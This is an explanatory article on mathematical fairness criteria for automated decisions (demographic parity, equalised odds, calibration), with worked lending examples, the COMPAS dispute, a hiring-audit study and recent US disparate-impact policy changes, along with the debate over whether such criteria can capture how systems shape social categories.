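# Mathematical fairness definitions for algorithms, and whether they can capture how systems shape social categories

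## Background: how an automated system sorts people, and what the dispute is about

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research, mostly within computer science, that studies whether automated decision systems treat groups of people alike. Its best-known tools are fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions a system must meet to count as fair. The three dominant criteria are demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives a favourable decision; equalised odds, which makes that comparison among people who had the same outcome; and calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group. All three start from a list of groups, such as races or sexes, that someone has already drawn up. Critics doubt that this is harmless, because the systems being tested may help create those groups.

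### From past records to a loan decision

Suppose a bank wants to automate its decisions on small loans. It starts with a table of past borrowers, with one row per person. Most of the columns hold features, meaning facts the bank knew when the person applied, such as income, existing debts, years at the same address, and earlier missed payments. Another column holds the outcome, whether the borrower repaid, which the bank would have liked to know in advance.

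Someone has to decide what "repaid" means. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) uses US credit data from 2003, in which the Federal Reserve, the central bank, counted people as bad risks if they fell 90 days behind on any account, or if a public record item or a new collection agency account appeared against them during the period. A bank that drew the line at 30 days would have a different outcome column and end up with a different system. The textbook describes creditworthiness as a construct that arose from the practical problem of lending, not something people have or lack like a driving licence.

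Training turns the table into a rule. A program searches for the way of combining the features that best matches the outcomes in the last column across all past borrowers. In a simple system, the result is a list of weights, such as points added for steady income and points subtracted for a missed payment. Nobody specifies in advance which features matter. The program uses whatever patterns reduce its errors, and as Barocas and colleagues point out, it has no general way to separate patterns that reflect real knowledge from those that past prejudice left in the records.

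The trained system gives each new applicant a score, in this example an estimate of the probability that the person will repay. The bank then chooses a threshold and lends to applicants who score above it. In the textbook's illustration, a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. If a repaid loan earns one unit, an applicant with a 90 per cent chance of repaying brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 units. An applicant with an 80 per cent chance brings an expected loss, since 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of repayment is 6/7, or about 86 per cent, so a bank that cared only about profit would set its threshold there. If defaults cost less, the threshold would fall, but the applicants' scores would not change.

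Deployment means using the system on real applicants. The bank then gathers new records and may add them to the table for the next round of training. These records are a skewed sample because applicants who are refused a loan have no chance to repay it or default, so the bank cannot tell from its own records whether a refusal was a mistake. The loans also change people's finances. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a cycle in which scores affect who gets loans, loans affect repayment histories, and those histories go into later scores. For such reasons, Barocas and colleagues draw the whole process as a loop from the state of the world through measurement, training and action, and back to the world.

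### Protected groups, and why people compare them

The bank can carry out all of these steps without knowing anyone's race or sex. But leaving those columns out of the table does little to remove the information, because many ordinary features are slightly correlated with group membership, and a program that combines enough of them can often recover the group with high accuracy.

A protected group is one that the law shields from discrimination. For American lenders, the main list is in a 1974 statute, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. It covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The statute also forbids creditors to discriminate against people because any of their income comes from public assistance.

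People compare groups because a single refusal rarely proves anything, since the bank can point to the applicant's low score. A pattern appears only when many decisions are compared, and overall accuracy can hide it, because a system that errs on 5 per cent of all applicants may err far more often on a small minority. The choice of groups also matters. In 2016 an investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that, in many US cities, the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share of White residents. Amazon said that it had based its decisions on cost and efficiency and that race was not a factor. Barocas and colleagues remark that there would have been no comparable outcry if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. The racial difference stands out because of the history of segregation and unequal treatment between Black and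 White residents.

A gap between groups does not by itself show who is at fault, because it may come from a prejudiced decision maker or from inequality that existed before the applicant reached the bank. Automation does not always widen the gap. The textbook cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate than manual underwriting.

American law has treated such gaps as evidence under the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The doctrine's use in lending is now in dispute. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, finalised a rule ending its use of disparate impact to enforce the 1974 statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The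 rule took effect on July 21. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), cautioned that courts might not accept the bureau's reading of the statute. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund.

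### Social construction and the argument about categories

A category is socially constructed if it exists, or has the meaning it has, because of social practices. Marital status, one of the grounds in the lending statute, is an easy case. Two people are married because registrars, courts and neighbours treat them as married, and no medical examination could reveal it. The marriage is still real and can decide who inherits a house, so "constructed" does not mean that a category is imaginary or that a person can simply opt out of it. The claim meets more resistance when applied to race and sex. People differ in body and ancestry whatever anyone thinks, but constructionists hold that a society determines which of those differences define a group and what follows from belonging to it. Barocas and colleagues offer a modest version of this idea when they write that race "is not a stable category"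 and ask whether someone with one Black and one Latino parent would have been more inclined to identify as Black in 2015 than in the 1980s.

The central argument against the fairness criteria builds on this idea. A test that compares groups requires people to be sorted into them beforehand, and it treats that sorting as fixed. But if a group's meaning depends partly on how institutions treat its members, then a system that decides who may borrow, and at what price, helps to shape that meaning. Suppose the bank's system refuses most applicants from the districts where one minority lives for twenty years. Families there rent when they might have owned. Insurers and employers start to treat an address there as a warning. Being turned down by banks becomes part of what it means to belong to the minority. An auditor who arrives in the twentieth year will find a gap in approval rates and may get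 the bank to close it. On the critics' view, the auditor's figures still omit the bank's part in making the two groups what they were by the time anyone compared them.

One can accept nearly all of that story and still doubt the conclusion. Refusing loans plainly changes what happens to a group's members. Most of the disagreement is about the further claim that it also changes the group itself, in the sense of what makes someone a member or what being a member means.

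Researchers in the field sometimes come close to the argument without making it. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that algorithms have begun to work like institutions and that they shape the world as well as describe it. Baumann observes that most fairness criteria are static, while the systems they are used to assess can change the society the measurements are based on. Both are referring to changes in opportunities, outcomes and data, and both still define groups in the usual way, by recorded attributes.

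### Two complaints that are easy to confuse with it

A well-known objection is that the criteria conflict. Groups often differ in their base rates, here the share of each group that repays. When they do, and the scores are imperfect, a bank cannot in general satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration together. This result is about proportions, so it would hold even if the groups were blood types, which banks play no part in creating. If everyone agreed to use a single criterion, the conflict would no longer matter in practice, but that agreement would not explain where the groups came from.

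A different objection is that the records put people in the wrong groups, or offer too few groups to choose from. Barocas and colleagues discuss a 2017 *New York Times* article that tracked the racial make-up of more than 100 American colleges and universities from 1980 to 2015 and reported that Black and Hispanic students had become more underrepresented at top colleges. The comparison left out a multiracial category that was added to the figures only in 2008, so some of the reported change may reflect students choosing a category that earlier students did not have. The 2003 credit data raise similar questions, because the textbook's analysis sorts 174,047 people into four groups, White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, using the race or ethnicity they had reported to the Social Security Administration.

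People who object to errors in the records assume that there is a right answer, or at least a better one, that the data don't contain, so better data would resolve their objection. The argument about how groups are made applies even when the records are perfectly accurate, because it concerns how belonging to a group came to mean what it does.

In practice the complaints overlap, sometimes within a sentence. The textbook, for example, moves from the difficulty of recording race to the claim that the way we measure race often changes how we conceive of it. A reader who takes the whole remark as a call for better forms will miss that second claim.

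### A short history of the field

In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace mathematical definitions of fairness to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when people began to ask whether the tests used by universities and employers discriminated in ways the new law forbade. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed that a test is biased if its predictions for one group are consistently too high or too low. Others proposed rival definitions, and by 1976 the literature contained close equivalents of the criteria now in use, along with proofs that some of them were incompatible. The work then largely stopped, and Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of the definitions in 1973, later judged the results "ultimately disappointing" because they had produced no agreed way to tell a fair test from an unfair one.

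Computer scientists and philosophers came to the subject differently. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, starts with Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped to computerise banking in the early 1950s and came to think that the computers had entrenched existing hierarchies. By the late 1990s, bias in computer systems was an established academic subject. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential scheme that divides bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, and technical bias comes from the constraints of the machinery. Emergent bias comes from the setting in which people use a system, so the scheme already included bias that arises after deployment.

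A few formal definitions of fairness appeared in the early 2010s, and two events in 2016 drew many more researchers to the subject. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published a criterion under the name equalised odds, and the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Researchers went on to propose dozens of criteria, often rediscovering the work of the 1970s. A 2018 conference tutorial, listed on the website of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and machine learning* (print edition 2023), was titled *21 fairness definitions and their politics*.

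From about 2019, a growing number of critics turned to social theory. That year, Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued that technical fixes for something as complex as justice can be ineffective or even dangerously misguided. Ruha Benjamin argued, also in 2019, that racial bias in technology, which others had seen as accidental, is often built in and hidden behind talk of progress. In 2020, Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen blamed a way of thinking they called algorithmic formalism, which is committed to neutrality and to rules that hold everywhere. In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach asked whether a stand-in such as income really captures socioeconomic status. OECS presents these writers as part of a broad move away from repairing data and models, but their targets differ. Jacobs and Wallach's question is closer to the complaint that records are bad than to the argument that systems make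 groups.

Technical work has continued alongside the criticism, and some of the researchers doing it acknowledge substantial limits. Barocas and colleagues say that none of the three main criteria can conclusively show that a system is fair. They defend studying individual decisions partly because it lets people bring a claim against a particular firm or agency that has the power to change what it does. Ferrara criticizes the early criteria for two other reasons. Auditors report a single figure without allowing for chance, which misleads them when a group is small, and they treat each person as unconnected to anyone else.

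## Demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration

The three criteria can be defined with four variables. A is the group recorded for a person. Y is the outcome, with Y=1 for an applicant who repays and Y=0 for one who defaults. S is the system's score, its estimate of the chance that Y=1. D is the decision, with D=1 for approval. P(D=1 | A=a) means the probability of approval among members of group a. Conditions to the right of the bar limit which people are considered.

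### The definitions and the ideas behind them

Demographic parity holds when P(D=1 | A=a) is the same for every group a. A lender that approves 40 per cent of one group must approve 40 per cent of every other group. The outcome Y does not appear in the formula, so an auditor can run the test without knowing who repaid. The moral idea behind it is that loans and jobs are goods to share out, and that a person's group should not affect their chance of getting one. Demographic parity appeals most to people who distrust the outcome records, or who think that groups repay at different rates because of earlier injustice.

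Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated two objections to demographic parity that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues raised in 2012. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants in one group and more or less at random in another, which can happen without malice if the lender has few past records for the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay, when groups repay at different rates. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that doctors do not want a system to predict an illness equally often in men and women when the illness is more common in one sex than the other.

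Equalised odds holds when P(D=1 | Y=y, A=a) is the same for every group, both for y=1 and for y=0. People who would repay (Y=1) must have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and so must people who would default (Y=0). Statisticians call these two approval rates the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. The moral idea is that people who would act the same way should be treated the same way, so a group may have a lower approval rate only to the extent that a smaller share of its members would repay.

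Hardt and his co-authors also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to cases where Y=1. Creditworthy applicants must have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, but the lender may approve future defaulters at different rates across groups. Both conditions depend heavily on how accurately Y is recorded. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, rearrest records overstate how often that group reoffends. A system with equal error rates against those records can still have unequal error rates when compared with what people did.

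Calibration holds when P(Y=1 | S=s, A=a) = s for every score s and every group a. If a calibrated score predicts loan repayment, 80 per cent of the people who score 0.8 in each group repay. The moral idea is that a score should mean the same thing for everybody, so that a loan officer who reads it has no reason to ask about the applicant's race. Hardt and colleagues discuss a slightly looser condition, under which the repayment rate at each score must match across groups but need not equal the score. They consider this weak protection, because a score built purely for accuracy, with group membership among its inputs, will tend to satisfy the condition. Such a score already reflects everything that group membership can reveal about repayment.

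Predictive parity applies the idea behind calibration to yes-or-no decisions. It holds when P(Y=1 | D=1, A=a) is the same for every group, which in lending means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group. A calibrated score does not guarantee this. Suppose a lender's score is calibrated in each of two groups, the lender approves everyone who scores 0.7 or more, and 200 people in each group qualify. In the first group, 100 of them score 0.9 and 100 score 0.7, so 160 should repay, or 80 per cent. In the second, 20 score 0.9 and 180 score 0.7, so 144 should repay, or 72 per cent.

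Much of the literature follows the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in calling the three families independence (demographic parity), separation (equalised odds) and sufficiency (calibration and predictive parity). In practice nobody expects exact equality, so most of the usual metrics, which Bian and You (2025) collect in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, measure the gap between two groups and compare it with a small tolerance. Bian and You complain that most of these definitions cover only one attribute with two values, such as male and female. Grazioso and colleagues add that many real decisions have more than two possible outcomes, and that reducing credit tiers or hospital triage levels to two classes can hide disparities between the levels.

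### A worked example

A lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues. Of these, 600 Greens and 300 Blues would repay. In both groups, the lender approves 80 per cent of the applicants who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 240 |
| Would default | 400 | 700 |
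| Would default, approved | 80 | 140 |
| All approved | 560 | 380 |
| Share of approved who repay | 85.7% | 63.2% |

Equalised odds holds because the lender's two rates are the same for Greens and Blues. Demographic parity fails because 56 per cent of Greens get a loan and 38 per cent of Blues do. Predictive parity also fails, because 480 of the 560 approved Greens repay, compared with 240 of the 380 approved Blues. Calibration fails too if the decision is treated as a crude score with two values. Any repayment probability assigned to "approved" would be wrong for at least one group. The same is true of "refused", since 27.3 per cent of refused Greens would have repaid and 9.7 per cent of refused Blues.

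A creditworthy Blue has no grievance against a creditworthy Green, because each had an 80 per cent chance of approval. But Blues receive 180 fewer loans than Greens, which matters to someone concerned with how much credit reaches them. Approved Blues also default at more than twice the rate of approved Greens, which concerns the lender's risk department. All three descriptions are correct, and the gaps come entirely from the difference in base rates. General theorems show that such differences are a source of conflict for any imperfect system.

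The criteria also require different data. An auditor can check demographic parity from the decisions alone. Predictive parity requires the repayment history of people who got loans. Equalised odds requires the number of refused applicants who would have repaid, which the lender doesn't have. Auditors therefore need an outcome that someone else recorded, such as whether a person defaulted on any account with any creditor, and that outcome may differ from the one the lender cares about.

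### Adjusting the thresholds

Few scores satisfy equalised odds straight after training. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust the decisions to satisfy it without retraining the system. Their method needs only the joint statistics of S, A and Y, and gives each group its own threshold.

If the lender sets the threshold for one group at the top of the scale, it approves nobody in that group, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both zero. As the threshold falls, both rates rise, reaching 100 per cent at the bottom of the scale, where the lender approves everybody. Plotting the two rates against each other at every threshold produces the group's ROC curve. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters in that group, the further the curve rises above the diagonal that random guessing would produce.

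The lender can easily achieve equal opportunity by choosing a target, such as approving 75 per cent of people who would repay, and setting each group's threshold to meet it. Equalised odds is harder because the approval rate among people who would default must also match, so the lender needs a point that lies on every group's ROC curve. The curves may meet only at their ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one.

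A lender can satisfy equalised odds by randomising some decisions. Suppose the score is less accurate for Blues than for Greens. If the lender is willing to approve 20 per cent of future defaulters in each group, a single threshold lets it approve 80 per cent of future repayers among Greens, but it can approve at most 65 per cent among Blues. To match the Blues' rates, the lender can toss a coin for each Green applicant to choose between a strict threshold, which passes 42 per cent of repayers and 2 per cent of defaulters, and a lax one, which passes 88 per cent and 38 per cent. The averages are 65 and 20 per cent. The lender has equalised the rates by making worse decisions about Greens. In general, for any given share of defaulters approved, equalised odds limits the share of repayers approved in every group to the most the lender can achieve for the group the score predicts least well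 at that share.

Hardt and his co-authors tested this on 301,536 scores from the Federal Reserve's 2003 credit data, using the same four racial groups and counting a debt 90 days overdue as a default. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82 per cent of borrowers do not default. With one threshold for everyone, the lender earned 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian ones. Profit fell to 92.8 per cent of the maximum under equal opportunity, 80.2 per cent under equalised odds and 69.8 per cent under demographic parity.

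The paper defends the expense as an incentive. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to learn which members of a small minority are creditworthy. Under equalised odds, its poor predictions about that minority reduce its profits in every group, and it can recover the money by collecting better data. In the meantime, the lender becomes more cautious, and creditworthy people in all groups find it slightly harder to borrow. The lender must also know each applicant's group when it decides, and treat two people with the same score differently because of it. That is risky to do openly under a statute that forbids creditors to discriminate by race.

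### Different causes, identical statistics

All of these criteria use only the joint distribution of A, Y and either S or D, that is, how often each combination of values occurs. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalised odds, call such criteria oblivious because they ignore what the features mean and how the score was produced. In the same paper, they prove that these criteria miss something important by constructing two situations that most people would judge differently but that have the same joint distribution.

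In one situation, group membership is directly associated with repayment. A feature X₂, such as a person's financial conduct, reflects whether the person repays and has no other connection with the group. Another feature, X₁, only indicates the person's group, as a great-great-grandfather's profession might. The most accurate score combines X₂ with group membership, which looks like profiling. In the other situation, group membership is associated with wealth, X₃, and wealth alone determines the chance of repaying. The most accurate score is then wealth itself. Many people would find that less objectionable, since the lender never looks at race.

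To make the numbers coincide, the proof codes A and Y as +1 or −1, with half the population in each group. In the profiling case, the probability that Y=+1 is 1/(1+e^(−2A)), or about 88 per cent in one group and 12 per cent in the other, and X₂ is Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The log-odds of repayment, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of repaying and the chance of defaulting, are then 2A + 2X₂. The 2A comes from the group's base rate, and the 2X₂ from how much more likely that value of X₂ is for a repayer than for a defaulter. The best score is therefore A + X₂, which is half the log-odds.

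In the wealth case, X₃ has the same distribution within each group that A + X₂ had before, and the log-odds of repayment are 2X₃, so the best score is now X₃. Each combination of values of A, Y and S is as common in this case as in the previous one, so someone who receives only those columns cannot tell which case produced them. Any test based on those columns must therefore give the same result for profiling by ancestry as for lending by wealth, and under equalised odds both scores fail.

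The corrected scores are also statistically identical in the two cases. In the profiling case, equalised odds leads the lender to make an innocuous change, dropping the group and using X₂, the person's own conduct. In the wealth case it leads to X₃ − A, which is wealth with a deduction for belonging to the richer group. The paper describes this as a form of "corrective discrimination", which some people would welcome and others would call unfair.

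Adding the features X₁, X₂ and X₃ to the table doesn't show which causal arrangement is correct. X₃ is exactly the sum of X₁ and X₂, and the data fit either arrangement. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge about what the features are and which ones influence the others. Causal definitions of fairness try to supply that knowledge.

A single constructed pair is enough to refute the claim that such statistics can always separate fair from unfair systems. It does not show that real data are usually this ambiguous, or that history and experiment could not settle a particular case. It also treats A as a fixed label, so it is not an argument about how groups come to exist. It is relevant to that argument, though, because the wealth gap in the second case might result from decades of refused loans, including the lender's own refusals, and the data columns would be the same. Hardt and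 his co-authors concluded that neither satisfying nor violating their criterion proves whether a system is fair, and that the criterion is useful for finding problems that deserve investigation.

### The four-fifths rule and disparate-impact law

American employment law has used a loose form of demographic parity for decades. Under the four-fifths rule, associated with the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, an investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact if the gap is also too large to attribute to chance. If the Greens and Blues had applied for jobs, the ratio would be 38/56, or 0.68, so an employer could satisfy equalised odds exactly and still fail the four-fifths rule.

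Failing the rule does not make an employer liable. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a plaintiff must first show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. A gap in selection rates is therefore a reason to investigate further, which is also how Hardt and his co-authors wanted their own metric to be used. European Union law is similar. Grazioso and colleagues explain that a statistical gap is not in itself discrimination but may shift the burden of proof to the organisation responsible. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it does not specify which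 metric to use.

The US federal government is now abandoning this approach well beyond lending. A 2025 executive order put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, and on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office held that the guidelines base liability on effects alone and "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related, and would require plaintiffs to show that the practice itself caused the gap and to identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans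 on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, and that the office's opinion relies on a concurrence that no other justice joined.

The office's worry about race-based decisions applies well to group-specific thresholds, which use race directly. It applies less well to the four-fifths rule, because an employer can also raise a low ratio by dropping a test that does not predict performance, or by finding one that predicts it with a smaller gap between groups.

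The Education Department ended its own disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). By 11 August the Federal Trade Commission had also pared back disparate impact, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. On 21 July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which tens of thousands of private employers break down their workforce by race and sex, a 60-year-old requirement according to Fortune (2026). Without these reports, the government would have less data for comparing groups. The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. Its published timetable scheduled a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, and by October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

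Withdrawing guidelines leaves the statute in force. Ogletree Deakins stresses that Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991 and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states argued more combatively, in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress has passed, and that unjustified disparate impacts remain unlawful under state and federal law. The guidance creates no new duties, but it warns employers and lenders in those states that the attorneys general still intend to check for disparate impacts.

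### Hiring tools that pass in aggregate

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits use impact ratios, the same quantity that the four-fifths rule uses. Their results depend on which decisions the auditor pools, and a study by researchers at Stanford and two other universities shows how much pooling can change them.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from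 that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the analysis counts scores above 0.5 as a recommendation. Applicants who score lower, about 42 per cent on average, are unlikely to have their applications read by a person.

The tool passes when all positions are pooled. It recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from White people, 56.8 per cent from Hispanic people, 53.3 per cent from Asian people and 52.5 per cent from Black people. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and White people, is 0.90, which is above 0.8. The company's researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion from aggregate figures.

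Bommasani and his co-authors then tested each position separately, because the federal guidance was written to catch discrimination by a single employer in a particular job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and corrected for false alarms from running hundreds of tests. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.32 per cent. Those positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black people and 14.74 per cent of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

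Pooling hides such gaps because they can offset one another. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the average looks fair. New York's official guidance appears to allow this averaging. It describes a vendor giving an auditor historical data from several employers, and its sample calculation seems to combine the data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. They also cite research showing that employers have wide discretion to decide that the law does not apply to them.

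The disparities appeared even though the games contain no obvious information about race and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model before use. It is hard to say how far the disparities amount to unfair treatment, because the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. They therefore could not test equalised odds or calibration, or tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well. About 62 per cent of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers think this makes their figures too low, because it conceals both affected applicants and affected positions. The data also come from one vendor with an unusual method, so the findings may not carry over to tools that read CVs.

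The study also found a pattern that comparing racial groups would miss. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections there matched what independent decisions would produce. The excess in the pymetrics data may therefore come from many employers relying on one vendor, although the two datasets also differ in other ways, including the kinds of job and the countries they cover.

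To find out whether the rejected people were unsuited to the work, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, where people apply somewhat more widely than they did but not everywhere, an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every position below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The applicants who got no recommendation from any position they applied to may differ in race and sex and have nothing in common except the way they played the games, and no law or audit lists them as a group.

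## Why the criteria conflict, and how people choose between them

### The COMPAS dispute

American courts use COMPAS to score defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The score draws on a questionnaire that covers past arrests, work, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family, but not race. Northpointe, the company that developed it, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

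*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica story, opens with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. A 41-year-old White man who had shoplifted tools, and had previously served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

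Two cases picked for contrast prove little about a score, so the reporters obtained the county's records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they followed 7,214 defendants for two years and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Here Y=1 means a new arrest and D=1 means a flag for higher risk, so D=1 is bad for the person, whereas in the loan example it was good. The figures below cover the two largest groups and are taken or calculated from the published counts.

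| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica stressed the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have been flagged as White defendants who did not, and White defendants who did reoffend were far more likely to have been rated low risk than Black defendants who did. COMPAS therefore fails equalised odds by a wide margin.

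Northpointe responded by citing the last row of the table, which shows that flagged defendants had roughly the same chance of rearrest whichever group they belonged to. This property is called predictive parity. Anthony Flores and two colleagues checked each score separately and reported that COMPAS was also calibrated by race. The two sides could disagree without either lying or miscalculating, because both took their figures from the same table.

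*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters had assembled their two-year sample, which left too many reoffenders in it. Correcting the error lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the share of flagged people who were rearrested. The correction barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

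Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for White ones. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times higher. She also showed that if a flag leads to a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between the groups, among people who do not reoffend, is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added twelve months, Black defendants who were not going to be rearrested would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their White counterparts.

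### The identity behind the conflict

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's complaint are connected by a simple equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate and FPR is its false positive rate, the share of people with Y=0 who get D=1. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with Y=1 who get D=0. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with D=1 who have Y=1. Predictive parity compares PPV across groups.

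The equation follows from counting the same people in two ways. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the system correctly picks out (1−FNR) × pN of them. Another (1−p)N do not have it, and the system wrongly picks out FPR × (1−p)N. Among everyone picked out, the ratio of wrong to right is (1−PPV)/PPV by definition. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

FPR × (1−p) / ((1−FNR) × p) = (1−PPV)/PPV,

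and moving p and FNR to the other side gives the identity. It contains no assumption about how the system works or what anyone intended.

We can check the equation against the Greens and Blues from the loan example. For the Greens, p is 0.6, so p/(1−p) is 1.5. The lender approved 480 repayers and 80 defaulters, so (1−PPV)/PPV is 80/480, or 1/6, and FNR is 0.2. The right-hand side is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2, which matches the lender's actual false positive rate. For the Blues, the three factors are 3/7, 140/240 and 0.8, and their product is also 0.2.

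Suppose a regulator orders the lender to make approved Blues repay as reliably as approved Greens, so that (1−PPV)/PPV falls to 1/6 for them too. If the lender still approves 80 per cent of creditworthy Blues, then by the identity its false positive rate for Blues must fall to 3/7 × 1/6 × 0.8, or about 5.7 per cent, while the rate for Greens stays at 20 per cent. A Blue who would default is then much less likely to get a loan than a Green who would default. If the lender instead tries to keep the false positive rate for Blues at 20 per cent, it approves 140 Blues who would default and needs 840 who would repay to meet the regulator's requirement, but there are only 300.

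The same thing happened in Broward County, where the base rates were about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants, making p/(1−p) much larger for Black defendants. Because PPV was roughly equal for the two groups, FPR and FNR could not both be equal. Chouldechova calculated that if PPV for Black defendants were held at the White figure of 59.1 per cent, lowering their FPR to the White rate would mean missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested.

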